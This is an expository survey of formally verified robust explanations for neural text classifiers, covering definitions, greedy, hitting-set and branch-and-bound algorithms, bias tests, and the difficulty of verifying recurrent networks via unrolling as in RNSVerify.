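# Robust explanations for recurrent neural networks and the verification tools they depend on

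## Robust explanations, recurrent networks and verification queries

A neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative returns a label without a reason. A local explanation identifies the part of the input that accounts for a single prediction, often a few words. Popular explainers such as LIME and Anchors find these words by sampling many alterations of the input and recording which ones change the label. They don't test the alterations outside the sample. In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) took 100 explanations that Anchors had produced for images of handwritten digits and overlaid each with 1,000 other images. The prediction stayed the same across all 1,000 overlays for only 37 of the explanations.

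A robust explanation is a set of input features, such as words, that provably guarantees the prediction however the other features vary within stated limits. The proof comes from a verifier, a program that establishes properties of a neural network for infinitely many inputs at once. Most verifiers handle feed-forward networks, whose output depends on the current input alone. Recurrent networks, common in speech recognition and translation, carry information from one step of a sequence to the next, which makes them harder to verify.

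### Recurrent networks and LSTMs

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector of real numbers, so that words used in similar ways are close together. A text becomes a list of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and replacing one word with another moves the corresponding vector from one point in space to another.

A recurrent network takes in these vectors one per time step. After step $t$ it holds a hidden state $h_t$, a vector that depends on the new word and on the previous hidden state. In a plain recurrent network the update is

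$$h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b),$$

where the matrices $W_h$ and $W_x$ and the vector $b$ stay the same at every step, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A final linear layer turns the last hidden state into one score per label, and the highest score gives the prediction.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) illustrates this with a network of one unit. Its weights are 1 and its nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so $h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t)$. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the hidden states 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The third state, 1, depends on the first two inputs as well as the third, which is why a change to an early word can have an effect many steps later.

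The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and gates that regulate what enters and leaves it. In the notation used here, the update equations that Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, work with are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{input gate:}\quad & i_t = \sigma(W_{ix}x_t + W_{ih}h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
\text{forget gate:}\quad & f_t = \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fh}h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
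\text{cell gate:}\quad & g_t = \tanh(W_{gx}x_t + W_{gh}h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
\text{output gate:}\quad & o_t = \sigma(W_{ox}x_t + W_{oh}h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\text{cell state:}\quad & c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
\text{hidden state:}\quad & h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

$\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A forget gate near 0 erases the old cell state, while one near 1 preserves it. Each unit computes three products per step: forget gate times old cell state, input gate times cell gate, and output gate times the tanh of the new cell state. A network with 32 units computes 1,920 such products for a 20-word text.

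Ko and colleagues call these products cross-nonlinearities and identify them as a main obstacle to verification. Sigmoid and tanh each take a single number as input, so two straight lines are enough to enclose the curve over any interval. A product varies with two numbers, both of which depend on the same word and the same earlier state. Another difficulty is that methods for feed-forward networks assume that all the input arrives at the first layer, whereas a recurrent network receives a new part of it at every step. Unrolling, which copies the network once per step, restores the usual arrangement but makes the network much larger.

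### What a robust explanation guarantees

The definition for text comes from La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*. Let $M$ be the classifier, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the embedded text and $F = \{1, \dots, n\}$ the set of its word positions. Each position $i$ has a perturbation set $B_i$, which contains $x_i$ and all the values that word may take once it is free. For a subset $E$ of $F$, the inputs to consider are those that agree with $x$ on $E$ and stay in the perturbation sets elsewhere:

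$$B_E(x) = \{x' : x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in E,\; x'_i \in B_i \text{ for } i \notin E\}.$$

The subset $E$ is a robust explanation of the prediction $M(x)$ if and only if

$$M(x') = M(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_E(x).$$

A word counts as one feature, so freeing it lets all the numbers in its vector change. The perturbation set may be a ball, meaning all vectors within a distance ε of the original, or the smallest box that encloses the embeddings of the word's $k$ nearest neighbours. Such a box also contains points that are not the embedding of any word, so the guarantee covers more than real substitutions. However, it does not cover a synonym whose embedding lies outside the box.

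The whole input is always a robust explanation. If $E = F$, no feature can change, so $B_F(x)$ contains only $x$ and the condition reduces to $M(x) = M(x)$. Every prediction therefore has at least one robust explanation, though this one is useless. The empty set is also a robust explanation when the label stays the same under every allowed change to the entire text. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the perturbations are too small to yield a meaningful explanation. Any set that contains a robust explanation is also one, because adding features to $E$ can only remove inputs from $B_E(x)$.

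Shorter explanations are more informative, but a short explanation can be either minimal or minimum. A robust explanation is minimal if removing any single feature makes it no longer robust. It is minimum if no other robust explanation has fewer features or, when features have different costs, a lower total cost. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a network that has three binary inputs, all set to 1. Fixing the first two inputs guarantees the label, but fixing either one alone does not, so the pair is minimal. Fixing only the third also guarantees the label, which makes it the only minimum explanation. The literature does not name the two kinds consistently. La Malfa and colleagues reserve "optimal robust explanation" for the lowest-cost kind, while Wu and colleagues use the same phrase for explanations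 that are only minimal.

The idea comes from logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, write the network as a set of constraints and look for a small part of the input that, together with those constraints, entails the prediction. Logicians call this kind of search abduction, hence "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, study the same notion for classifiers with yes-or-no features. They call it a "sufficient reason" (earlier work used "PI-explanation") and define it as a minimal set of an instance's characteristics that guarantees the decision. In one of their examples, a college admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and also meets at least one of three conditions, which are having applied before, having a high grade average and having work experience. Greg passed,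 has applied before and has work experience. His admission therefore has two sufficient reasons, the exam with the earlier application and the exam with the work experience, and the logic gives no basis for choosing between them.

In both frameworks, the free features may take any value. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this is too strict a requirement for text classifiers, because hardly any prediction stays the same when those features can be arbitrary vectors in a high-dimensional continuous space. The explanation would then usually be the whole text. Restricting the free features to perturbation sets avoids this, but the guarantee then holds only within those sets.

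### Verification queries and their answers

To check a candidate explanation $E$, one searches for an exception. A verification query $\langle P, N, Q \rangle$ is the question of whether any input that satisfies the condition $P$ makes the network $N$ produce an output that satisfies the condition $Q$. For an explanation, $P$ fixes the features in $E$ at their original values and confines the others to their perturbation sets, and $Q$ is the condition that the label differs from the original.

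The verifier can return "proved", which means that no such input exists and $E$ is a robust explanation. It can also return "unknown" or a counterexample, which is an allowed input that changes the prediction. The one-unit network of Jacoby and colleagues illustrates "proved" and the counterexample. They let every input range from −3 to 3 over five time steps and look for an output of 16 or more. Each step adds at most 3, so the output cannot exceed 15, and the answer is "proved". If they had looked for an output of 15 or more, five inputs of 3 would be a counterexample.

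A verifier is sound if every property it reports as "proved" holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "proved" or gives a counterexample, never "unknown". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats false counterexamples as a failure of soundness, while *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats them as a failure of completeness. The difference matters little to users, who can check a counterexample by running the network once on the returned input.

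Complete verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks and linear conditions, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Incomplete verifiers save time by computing an enclosure that contains all possible outputs but is wider than the exact set. When the enclosure crosses the boundary between two labels, the property may still hold, but the verifier can't confirm it. *FAME* (2026) describes this problem for explanation checks, where the verifier returns "don't know" for an explanation that may be valid.

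Completeness also depends on the functions the network computes. The method in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) is complete only if linear real arithmetic can express all of them. It can express ReLU, but not the sigmoid, the tanh or the three products in an LSTM, so the method is not complete for LSTMs.

A verifier that is sound in theory can still be wrong in practice, and so can the robust explanations that depend on it, for two reasons. First, the implementation may contain bugs that void the guarantee, which is the concern behind *SoundnessBench* (2024). Second, the proof applies to the network as a mathematical function, but a deployed network computes with limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this discrepancy with constructions that mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

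### Freeing one word at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues compute a minimal explanation with a greedy algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed and goes through them in some order. For each feature, it submits a query in which that feature and all those already freed can vary. If the answer is "proved", the algorithm removes the feature from the explanation. Otherwise, the feature stays fixed. The algorithm never revisits a feature, so an input with $n$ features takes $n$ queries.

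Suppose the text is "warm witty brilliant" and the network is again the single-unit one. The embeddings are single numbers: 1 for "warm", 1 for "witty" and 3 for "brilliant". The label is positive when the final hidden state is at least 3, and for this text it is 5. When a word is free, its embedding can move in either direction, by up to 1 for "warm" and "witty" and up to 2 for "brilliant".

| Order | Free words | Lowest final state | Answer | Consequence |
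|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | warm | 4 | proved | "warm" stays free |
| Forwards | warm, witty | 3 | proved | "witty" stays free |
| Forwards | warm, witty, brilliant | 1 | counterexample (0, 0, 1) | "brilliant" stays fixed |
| Backwards | brilliant | 3 | proved | "brilliant" stays free |
| Backwards | brilliant, witty | 2 | counterexample (1, 0, 1) | "witty" stays fixed |
| Backwards | brilliant, warm | 2 | counterexample (0, 1, 1) | "warm" stays fixed |

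The algorithm ends with "brilliant" alone when it goes forwards, and with "warm" and "witty" when it goes backwards. Both sets are minimal, but only the first is minimum.

A second pass would change nothing, because freeing more words only adds inputs, so a counterexample found early in the pass remains valid at the end. Trying to remove features in pairs is also unnecessary. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) observes that if a set guarantees the prediction but is not minimal, it always contains a single feature that can be removed without losing the guarantee.

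Finding a minimum explanation, by contrast, may take a number of queries exponential in the number of features. A text of 50 words has about $10^{15}$ subsets. Good algorithms use counterexamples to skip most of them, since every robust explanation must fix at least one word that a given counterexample altered, but the worst case is still exponential. Ignatiev and colleagues compared minimal and minimum explanations on networks with one hidden layer of at most 20 neurons. For a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, using a mixed-integer linear programming solver for the queries, minimal explanations averaged 11.4 features and took 0.06 seconds each, while minimum explanations averaged 9.4 features and took 2.9 seconds. On three of their twelve datasets, the search for minimum explanations did not get through all the samples in half an hour. On digit images with 784 pixels, a minimal explanation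 took 53 seconds on average, and the search found no minimum explanation within an hour.

In practice, the explanation depends heavily on the order in which the greedy pass frees pixels. When Ignatiev and colleagues started from the top left corner, their explanations consisted of the bottom part of the image, which was logically correct but gave a viewer very little information. Wu and colleagues measure how much changing each pixel shifts the network's confidence, then free the least influential pixels first. Their explanations for digits averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 for random orders.

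When the verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm keeps the feature fixed. The explanation is still robust as long as the verifier is sound, but it may be longer than necessary. For example, if a verifier could show only that the final state in the second forward query stays above 2.8, when the true minimum is 3, "witty" would stay fixed and the pass would end with "witty" and "brilliant". Wu and colleagues measured this effect by replacing their complete verifier with a faster incomplete one. The average explanation for digits grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. For traffic signs, where they allowed much smaller perturbations, the size rose only from 357 to 385 pixels and the time hardly changed. The complete verifier also had a limit of 300 seconds per query, and a query that times out is as inconclusive as an "unknown".

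The greedy algorithm does not refer to the type of network, so the verifier can be replaced. Common file formats make this easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared the competing tools on networks in the ONNX format and specifications in the VNNLIB format. For recurrent networks, though, it is far from obvious which verifier to use. La Malfa and colleagues ran their experiments only on fully connected and convolutional networks. For a recurrent network with a 50-word text, one minimal explanation would need 50 queries. Each query would fix some time steps and leave others free, and each free word affects every hidden state after it. What must a verifier for recurrent networks provide to make computing such explanations possible?

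## Optimal robust explanations for text classifiers

In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues presented what was, to their knowledge, the first method for explaining text classifiers that proves its explanations are robust and have minimum cost. Their two algorithms for finding these optimal robust explanations (OREs) do not depend on the type of network. They run the network on examples and query a verifier about it, so they also show which queries a verifier for recurrent networks would have to answer.

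### Perturbation sets and costs

An ORE's guarantee depends on whether the free words move within ε-balls or boxes. The ε-ball comes from computer vision, where ε limits the change in a pixel's intensity. In an embedding space, ε is harder to interpret because a distance of 0.05 may include several similar words or none.

The k-nearest-neighbour box starts from actual words. If $N_k(w)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of the word $w$, and $e(v)$ is the embedding of a word $v$, each of the $d$ coordinates ranges between the neighbours' lowest and highest values:

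$$B(w) = \prod_{j=1}^{d}\Big[\min_{v \in N_k(w)} e(v)_j,\ \max_{v \in N_k(w)} e(v)_j\Big].$$

The convex hull of the same embeddings would fit more tightly, but verifiers handle separate intervals more efficiently. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most of their experiments because $k$ was easier to interpret and tune than ε, and because verification took less time.

They also trained the embeddings on the sentiment task, which brings words that tend to occur with the same label closer together. The neighbours of a positive word are therefore likely to be positive too, whether or not they are synonyms, so a box around "brilliant" mostly covers changes that a reader would expect to preserve the sentiment.

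Each word has a positive cost $C(w)$, and an ORE is a robust explanation with the lowest total cost:

$$E^* \in \arg\min_{E \subseteq F} \sum_{i \in E} C(w_i) \quad \text{such that } E \text{ is robust.}$$

Giving some words higher costs makes the search less likely to select them. Every cost is positive, so dropping an unnecessary word always lowers the total. An ORE has the minimum total cost, so it is also minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary words.

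Enlarging the perturbation sets can never lower the ORE's cost, since an explanation that is robust to large changes is also robust to small ones. This is why unbounded perturbations are a problem for text. In La Malfa and colleagues' example, the ten-word review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the shortest robust explanation for ε-balls is the whole review at ε = 0.1, so it must also be the whole review for every larger ε and for unbounded perturbations. The problem can also arise with much simpler data. On nine of the twelve datasets that Ignatiev and colleagues used, at least one sample had a minimal explanation that contained every feature.

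### Collecting counterexamples

The first algorithm, an extension of one by Ignatiev and colleagues, collects the set of words that each counterexample altered. A robust explanation must fix at least one word from every such set, which makes it a hitting set of the collection. The algorithm starts with an empty collection, Γ, and repeats four steps:

1. Find the cheapest hitting set $E$ of Γ.
2. Send a query to the verifier, either Marabou or Neurify, with the words in $E$ fixed and all the others free within their perturbation sets.
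3. If the answer is "proved", return $E$.
4. If the answer is a counterexample, add the set of words that it altered to Γ and go back to step 1.

The verifier has proved that the returned set is robust. The set also has the lowest cost of any robust explanation, because every robust explanation hits all the sets in Γ and no set with a lower cost does.

The text "warm witty brilliant" and the one-unit network from the greedy example illustrate the process. Suppose each word costs 1.

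| Round | Fixed words | Lowest final state | Answer | Set added to Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | counterexample (0, 0, 1) | warm, witty, brilliant |
| 2 | warm | 2 | counterexample (1, 0, 1) | witty, brilliant |
| 3 | witty | 2 | counterexample (0, 1, 1) | warm, brilliant |
| 4 | brilliant | 3 | proved | – |

In round 2, any of the three words would have hit the only set in Γ, so choosing "warm" was arbitrary. By round 4, "brilliant" was the only word that hit all three sets.

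The first counterexample altered every word, so it ruled out only the empty explanation. With long texts and large perturbation sets, the search can collect many such uninformative counterexamples, and La Malfa and colleagues found that it often had difficulty finishing. They added a routine that looks for sparse attacks, counterexamples that alter only a few words. If the routine had found (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) right after round 1, the next proposal would have been "brilliant", and the search would have taken two queries rather than four.

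The routine searches for attacks without a verifier. It generates a random batch of attempts, each shifting the embeddings of a few words within the perturbation sets in a direction that increases the network's error. It keeps the attempts that change the label, then tries again with fewer words. Running the network is enough to confirm an attack, so this shortcut doesn't weaken the final guarantee. The last query, which ends in "proved", still has to go to Marabou or Neurify.

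### Searching for the largest set of free words

The second algorithm looks for the set of words with the highest total cost that can all be free at once. The remaining words form the ORE. *Minimum Satisfying Assignments for SMT* (Dillig, Dillig and colleagues, 2012) developed the method for logical formulas. A satisfying partial assignment gives values to some of a formula's variables so that the formula is true whatever values the other variables take. Those other variables form a universal set. The assignment with the lowest cost leaves the universal set with the highest cost, which Dillig and colleagues call a maximum universal subset. A greedy search wouldn't be enough, because a minimal assignment can be arbitrarily far from the one with the lowest cost.

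For a text classifier, the formula states that the label stays the same under every allowed perturbation, and the universal set consists of the free words. The search considers one word at a time, and records the cost of the best set of free words found so far:

1. If freeing all the remaining candidates could not beat the best set so far, abandon this branch.
2. Otherwise, choose a candidate and ask Marabou or Neurify whether the label stays the same when this word joins those already free.
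3. If the answer is "proved", free the word. Then test each remaining candidate with a further query, discard those that can no longer join the free words, and continue the search with the rest.
4. Search the alternative branch, in which the chosen word stays fixed, and keep the better of the two results.

La Malfa and colleagues call the filtering in step 3 "shrink". It never discards a useful word, because a candidate that fails now would still fail after the search freed more words.

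If the search starts with "warm" in the same example, the verifier proves that this word can be free. Shrink then keeps "witty" as a candidate but discards "brilliant", since freeing "warm" and "brilliant" together lets the final state fall to 2. The search frees "witty" next, which gives a set with a cost of 2. In the other branch, where "warm" stays fixed, the only candidates are "witty" and "brilliant". They could at best equal that cost, so the search abandons the branch without another query. The explanation is again "brilliant".

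This search also takes exponential time in the worst case. The order in which it tries the words makes a large difference. It is best to start with words that are likely to fail the test in step 2, because each failure removes a whole branch. La Malfa and colleagues also try words with higher penalties first.

An incomplete verifier would affect the two algorithms differently. The hitting-set search depends on counterexamples, so if the verifier returns "unknown", it has no set to add to Γ unless the attack routine finds one. The branch-and-bound search can keep the word fixed, as the greedy algorithm does, but may then miss the minimum. If time runs out, branch and bound may already have found a robust but suboptimal explanation, whereas every set that the hitting-set search has tried has failed.

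### Networks, texts and running times

The experiments used three collections of texts labelled by sentiment: SST (sentences from film reviews), Twitter posts, and IMDB (longer film reviews). La Malfa and colleagues selected 40 texts from each, half positive and half negative. They deliberately included strongly worded texts and some that classifiers often get wrong, such as those with double negations, so the texts are not a random sample. The networks were fully connected or convolutional and had three to six layers.

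| | SST | Twitter | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts explained | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Words per text | 10–50 | 10–50 | 25–100 |
| Network parameters | 1,300–10,000 | 3,000–18,000 | 5,000–17,000 |
| Test accuracy | 0.82–0.89 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.69–0.81 |

Each word embedding had only five numbers, so a 100-word text came to 500 numbers. La Malfa and colleagues chose this size as the best trade-off between accuracy and the guarantees they needed to prove. They considered it adequate for sentiment analysis, but noted that embedding quality matters more in harder tasks, such as classification into many classes.

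Computing the explanations required two verifiers because neither suited both fully connected and convolutional networks. Marabou, which solves logical constraints that encode the network, was fast on fully connected ReLU networks but used a lot of memory on convolutional ones. Neurify handled convolutional networks more efficiently. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) describes how Neurify encloses the network's output between linear bounds, refines them with a linear solver and returns concrete counterexamples. It scaled to networks with more than 10,000 ReLU nodes. However, it accepted inputs only as square two-dimensional grids, which is awkward for text.

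La Malfa and colleagues list running times for five short texts with ε-balls and a limit of two hours:

| Text | ε | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 88 s | 9 s | 48 s |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 115 s | 10 s | 0.4 s |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | timeout | 79 s | 0.8 s |
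| "so your entire day was spent doing chores" (shortened) | 0.1 | timeout | 1,521 s | 0.4 s |
| "I just seen ur tweetz plz write bak" (shortened) | 0.05 | timeout | 159 s | 931 s |

Sparse attacks made the hitting-set search about ten times faster on the first two texts and let it finish on the other three. La Malfa and colleagues chose these texts to show the benefit of the attacks, so the speed-up may not be typical. Branch and bound was far faster on three of the texts but several times slower on the other two, and text length is a poor guide to which algorithm will be faster.

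In a second comparison, running time rose quickly with ε. The figures appear to be midpoints with half-ranges (one is 63.70 ± 63.69 seconds). If so, the slowest case at ε = 0.01 took branch and bound 16 seconds and hitting sets 127 seconds. At ε = 0.1, the slowest cases took about 5,100 and 7,100 seconds (almost two hours) respectively. The shortest explanation grew from no words to five. For some texts and values of ε, the search didn't finish, which was one reason for switching to boxes. The largest model that either algorithm could handle was a fully connected network with 100 input words.

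The explanations were generally short and consistent with the predicted sentiment, although La Malfa and colleagues support this with selected examples rather than a study of readers. Less accurate classifiers gave less sensible explanations, some of which included words such as "film" and "and". This reflects the classifier more than the method, since an ORE contains whatever words are needed to keep the network's prediction the same.

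OREs can also help diagnose mistakes. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. La Malfa and colleagues concluded from the ORE that the network could not recognise "not" and "dreadful" as a double negation and treated "not" as a sign of a negative review. The ORE supports this diagnosis but does not prove it, because it shows which words are sufficient for the prediction, not how the network combines them.

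### How robust are Anchors explanations?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced rules that are "sufficient" for a prediction with high probability. For text, an anchor is a set of words $E$ whose presence should keep the label the same. Its precision is the probability that this happens when the rest of the text varies at random:

$$\text{prec}(E) = \Pr\big(M(x') = M(x) \mid x' \text{ agrees with } x \text{ on } E\big).$$

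The probability is taken over a chosen distribution of altered texts. If that distribution stays within the perturbation sets, every robust explanation has a precision of 1. An explanation with a precision of 1 isn't necessarily robust, because the inputs that change the label may be too rare for a sample to include.

La Malfa and colleagues generated anchors using the standard distribution, in which a language model proposes replacement words, and then tested each anchor for robustness with a verifier. The boxes enclosed 15 neighbours per word for the fully connected networks and 25 for the convolutional ones.

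| Network | Dataset | Average precision | Robust anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

These percentages probably represent very few texts. If the test used the 40 texts selected from each dataset, 12.5% is five anchors and 7.5% is three. But almost all the anchors failed despite their high precision. La Malfa and colleagues had reason to expect a better result, because the boxes were small compared with the range of texts the language model could produce.

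But the robustness test is much stricter than the precision estimate. An anchor fails if there is a single counterexample anywhere in the boxes, even one that isn't the embedding of any real text. The results therefore show that high precision doesn't guarantee robustness, but they don't show how often real word substitutions would make an anchor fail. La Malfa and colleagues point out that Anchors was not designed to provide such guarantees.

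### Requiring and excluding words

An anchor that fails the test can still be extended into a robust explanation. An include constraint requires the explanation to contain a given set of words, here the anchor's, and the search then finds the additional words with the lowest total cost. If all words have the same cost, the result is the smallest robust extension of the anchor. A robust extension always exists because the whole text is robust.

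An exclude constraint forbids certain words from the explanation, so it may have no solution. La Malfa and colleagues implement it in the hitting-set search by giving each forbidden word a greater weight than all the permitted words combined. Because the search minimizes total weight, it uses a forbidden word only if every robust explanation contains one. In branch and bound, the forbidden words are left free to vary from the start.

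Exclude constraints can be used to test for bias. Darwiche and Hirth consider a decision biased if changing only protected features, which should have no influence, could change the decision. In a film review, the director's name might be a protected feature. La Malfa and colleagues adopt this definition but allow only changes within the perturbation sets. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every robust explanation contains a protected word.

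The proof also shows that a single query is enough to test a decision for bias. The query fixes all the unprotected words and frees the protected ones. If the query is proved, the unprotected words form a robust explanation, so the decision is unbiased. If it returns a counterexample, the decision is biased by definition. No smaller set of unprotected words can be robust either, because the same counterexample would still be allowed. The test therefore does not require a full ORE search, though such a search does show which other words the decision depends on.

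In one example, a fully connected network classified the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida" with ε = 0.05. Every robust explanation included "Derrida", and the ORE contained seven of the ten words. Another example concerned the names of the actor Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor, with boxes that enclosed $k = 375$ neighbours per word. Bias found in small boxes persists in larger ones, but bias at $k = 375$ does not imply bias at $k = 25$.

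An unbiased decision can still reveal a biased classifier. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) gives the example of an applicant whose decision has five sufficient reasons, three of which include coming from a rich hometown, a protected feature. The other two do not, so this decision is unbiased, but the classifier must make a biased decision about some other applicant. The same argument applies to bounded perturbations. If a minimal robust explanation contains a protected word, allowing that word to vary produces a counterexample, and restoring its original value restores the label. The two inputs differ only in the protected word but receive different labels. Neither input has to correspond to a real text, though, so the bias may lie at points in the embedding space that no real text can produce.

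La Malfa and colleagues describe robustness verification as "arguably simpler" than deriving a robust explanation, which requires many such checks. They did not test any recurrent networks, although they cite POPQORN as an existing verification method. Both searches could run unchanged on a recurrent network if a verifier could perform the robustness checks. The most direct way to do these checks is to unroll the network and pass the unrolled copy to a feed-forward verifier.

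## Unrolling the network over time with RNSVerify

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) took this direct approach with RNSVerify, which they presented in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. They knew of no earlier method for verifying recurrent networks. In 2020, Jacoby and colleagues still described unrolling as the only general approach they knew of, although POPQORN had appeared by then.

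RNSVerify was built for controllers rather than classifiers. At each step, a recurrent network with ReLU units receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action based on all the observations so far. The action changes the environment, which produces the next observation. The tool checks conditions such as "after five steps, the cart is at most 10 units from the start of the track". Its method of converting the network's memory into a form a solver can handle is the part relevant to explanations.

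### Copying the network

Unrolling for $n$ steps produces $n$ copies of the hidden layer, each of which feeds its hidden state to the next. The input for step 5 must therefore be carried from the first layer to the fifth copy, and Akintunde and colleagues offer two ways to do this. "Input on start" multiplies every input by the matrix $W_x$ in the first layer and carries each result forward to the step that uses it. "Input on demand" carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one at the step that uses it. The nodes that carry values forward must leave them unchanged, so they can't apply a ReLU, which would turn negative values into zero.

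Both versions compute the same function as the recurrent network on every sequence of length $n$, but they differ in size. For every step still to come, input on start carries one number per hidden unit, while input on demand carries one per input coordinate. Akintunde and colleagues' test network had 16 hidden units and two numbers per input, so input on demand was much smaller. Input on start would be smaller for a text classifier with 64 hidden units and 300-number embeddings.

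### From copies to a mixed-integer linear program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. The weighted sums in a network are already linear. Each ReLU has two cases, and a variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1 chooses between them. If $p$ is the number that enters the ReLU, $h$ is the result, and $p$ is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, a standard encoding is

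$$h \ge p, \quad h \ge 0, \quad h \le p - l(1-\delta), \quad h \le u\,\delta, \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $h = p$, and setting $\delta = 0$ forces $h = 0$. If $p$ can never be negative, then $h = p$ and the ReLU needs no $\delta$.

An explanation query adds to this encoding an equation for each fixed word and an interval for each coordinate of each free word. The solver then searches for an output with a different label. In the "warm witty brilliant" example, "warm" and "witty" range from 0 to 2 and "brilliant" from 1 to 5. No sum can be negative, so every ReLU returns its input unchanged and the final state is $h_3 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. Minimizing this sum over the free words gives the same lowest final states as before. If "warm" could fall to −1, the ReLU at the first step would have two cases and need its own $\delta$.

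RNSVerify passes the program to Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete for properties over a bounded number of steps. When a property fails, the tool returns a sequence of states and actions that violates it. For controllers, the soundness and completeness guarantee applies to a linear approximation of the environment, whose real dynamics may differ. A text classifier has no environment to approximate, so the encoding would be exact apart from rounding errors in the solver.

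### The pendulum test

Akintunde and colleagues tested RNSVerify on a simulated pendulum that a controller with 16 hidden units had learned to balance by pushing left or right. The pendulum started upright or leaning slightly to the right, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.3. The property to verify was that after $n$ steps the pendulum would lean left by no more than an angle $\varepsilon$. They checked this for four values of $\varepsilon$ and up to eight steps on a laptop-class processor.

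| Steps | Variables, input on start | Variables, input on demand | Slowest query, input on start | Slowest query, input on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 7.2 s | 5.4 s |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 74 s | 14 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693 s | 0.7 s |

Akintunde and colleagues write that input on demand was faster in all cases, but their figures contain five exceptions, all at two or three steps. A solver can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof has to exclude every possibility, so time need not rise steadily with length. This can explain the drop to 0.7 seconds at eight steps. One counterexample, for three steps and $\varepsilon = \pi/70$, showed the controller pushing left at every step while the pendulum fell to the left.

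The number of variables grows with the cube of the number of steps (the published counts fit cubic polynomials exactly). A controller acts at every step, and RNSVerify unrolls the network again for each action, so the program contains unrollings of length 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each unrolling also carries forward the inputs it has not yet processed. A text classifier needs only one unrolling because it gives its label once, after the last word. The growth in the table therefore overstates how many variables a text query would need, although most texts are far longer than eight steps.

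### Where recurrence adds cost

Even a single unrolling produces a large network. Jacoby and colleagues count $(t-1) \cdot n$ new nodes for a network with $n$ memory units and $t$ time steps. With 64 units and 50 words, that is 49 × 64 = 3,136 added nodes, or 3,200 in total. If each needs its own $\delta$, there are $2^{3200}$ combinations. Solvers exclude most combinations without trying them, but the worst case remains exponential. Neurify has handled more than 10,000 ReLU nodes, so 3,200 may be feasible, but Jacoby and colleagues note that practical applications can involve hundreds of steps.

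The arrangement of the nodes matters as well as their number. An unrolled network applies the same weights at every step, so an error in the bounds at one step feeds into the next, where the same error occurs again. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a small example. At each step, a network receives two new inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and computes

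$$a = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad b = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \quad z_t = \max(0, a - b + z_{t-1}),$$

starting from $z_0 = 0$. The value $a$ can never exceed $b$, so $z_t$ is always 0. Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, finds that $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 0 and 2. It has lost the connection between them, and concludes that $a - b$ could be as high as 1. The upper bound on $z_t$ is then 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. To prove that $z_3$ is at most 2, the interval method is too weak, although the true value is 0.

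After 50 steps the bound would be 50. The recurrent weight here is 1, so each step adds the same error. With a weight of 2, the old error would double at each step, and the bound after 50 steps would exceed $10^{15}$. With a weight of one half, it would stay below 2. How fast the bounds loosen depends on the trained weights as well as the length of the text.

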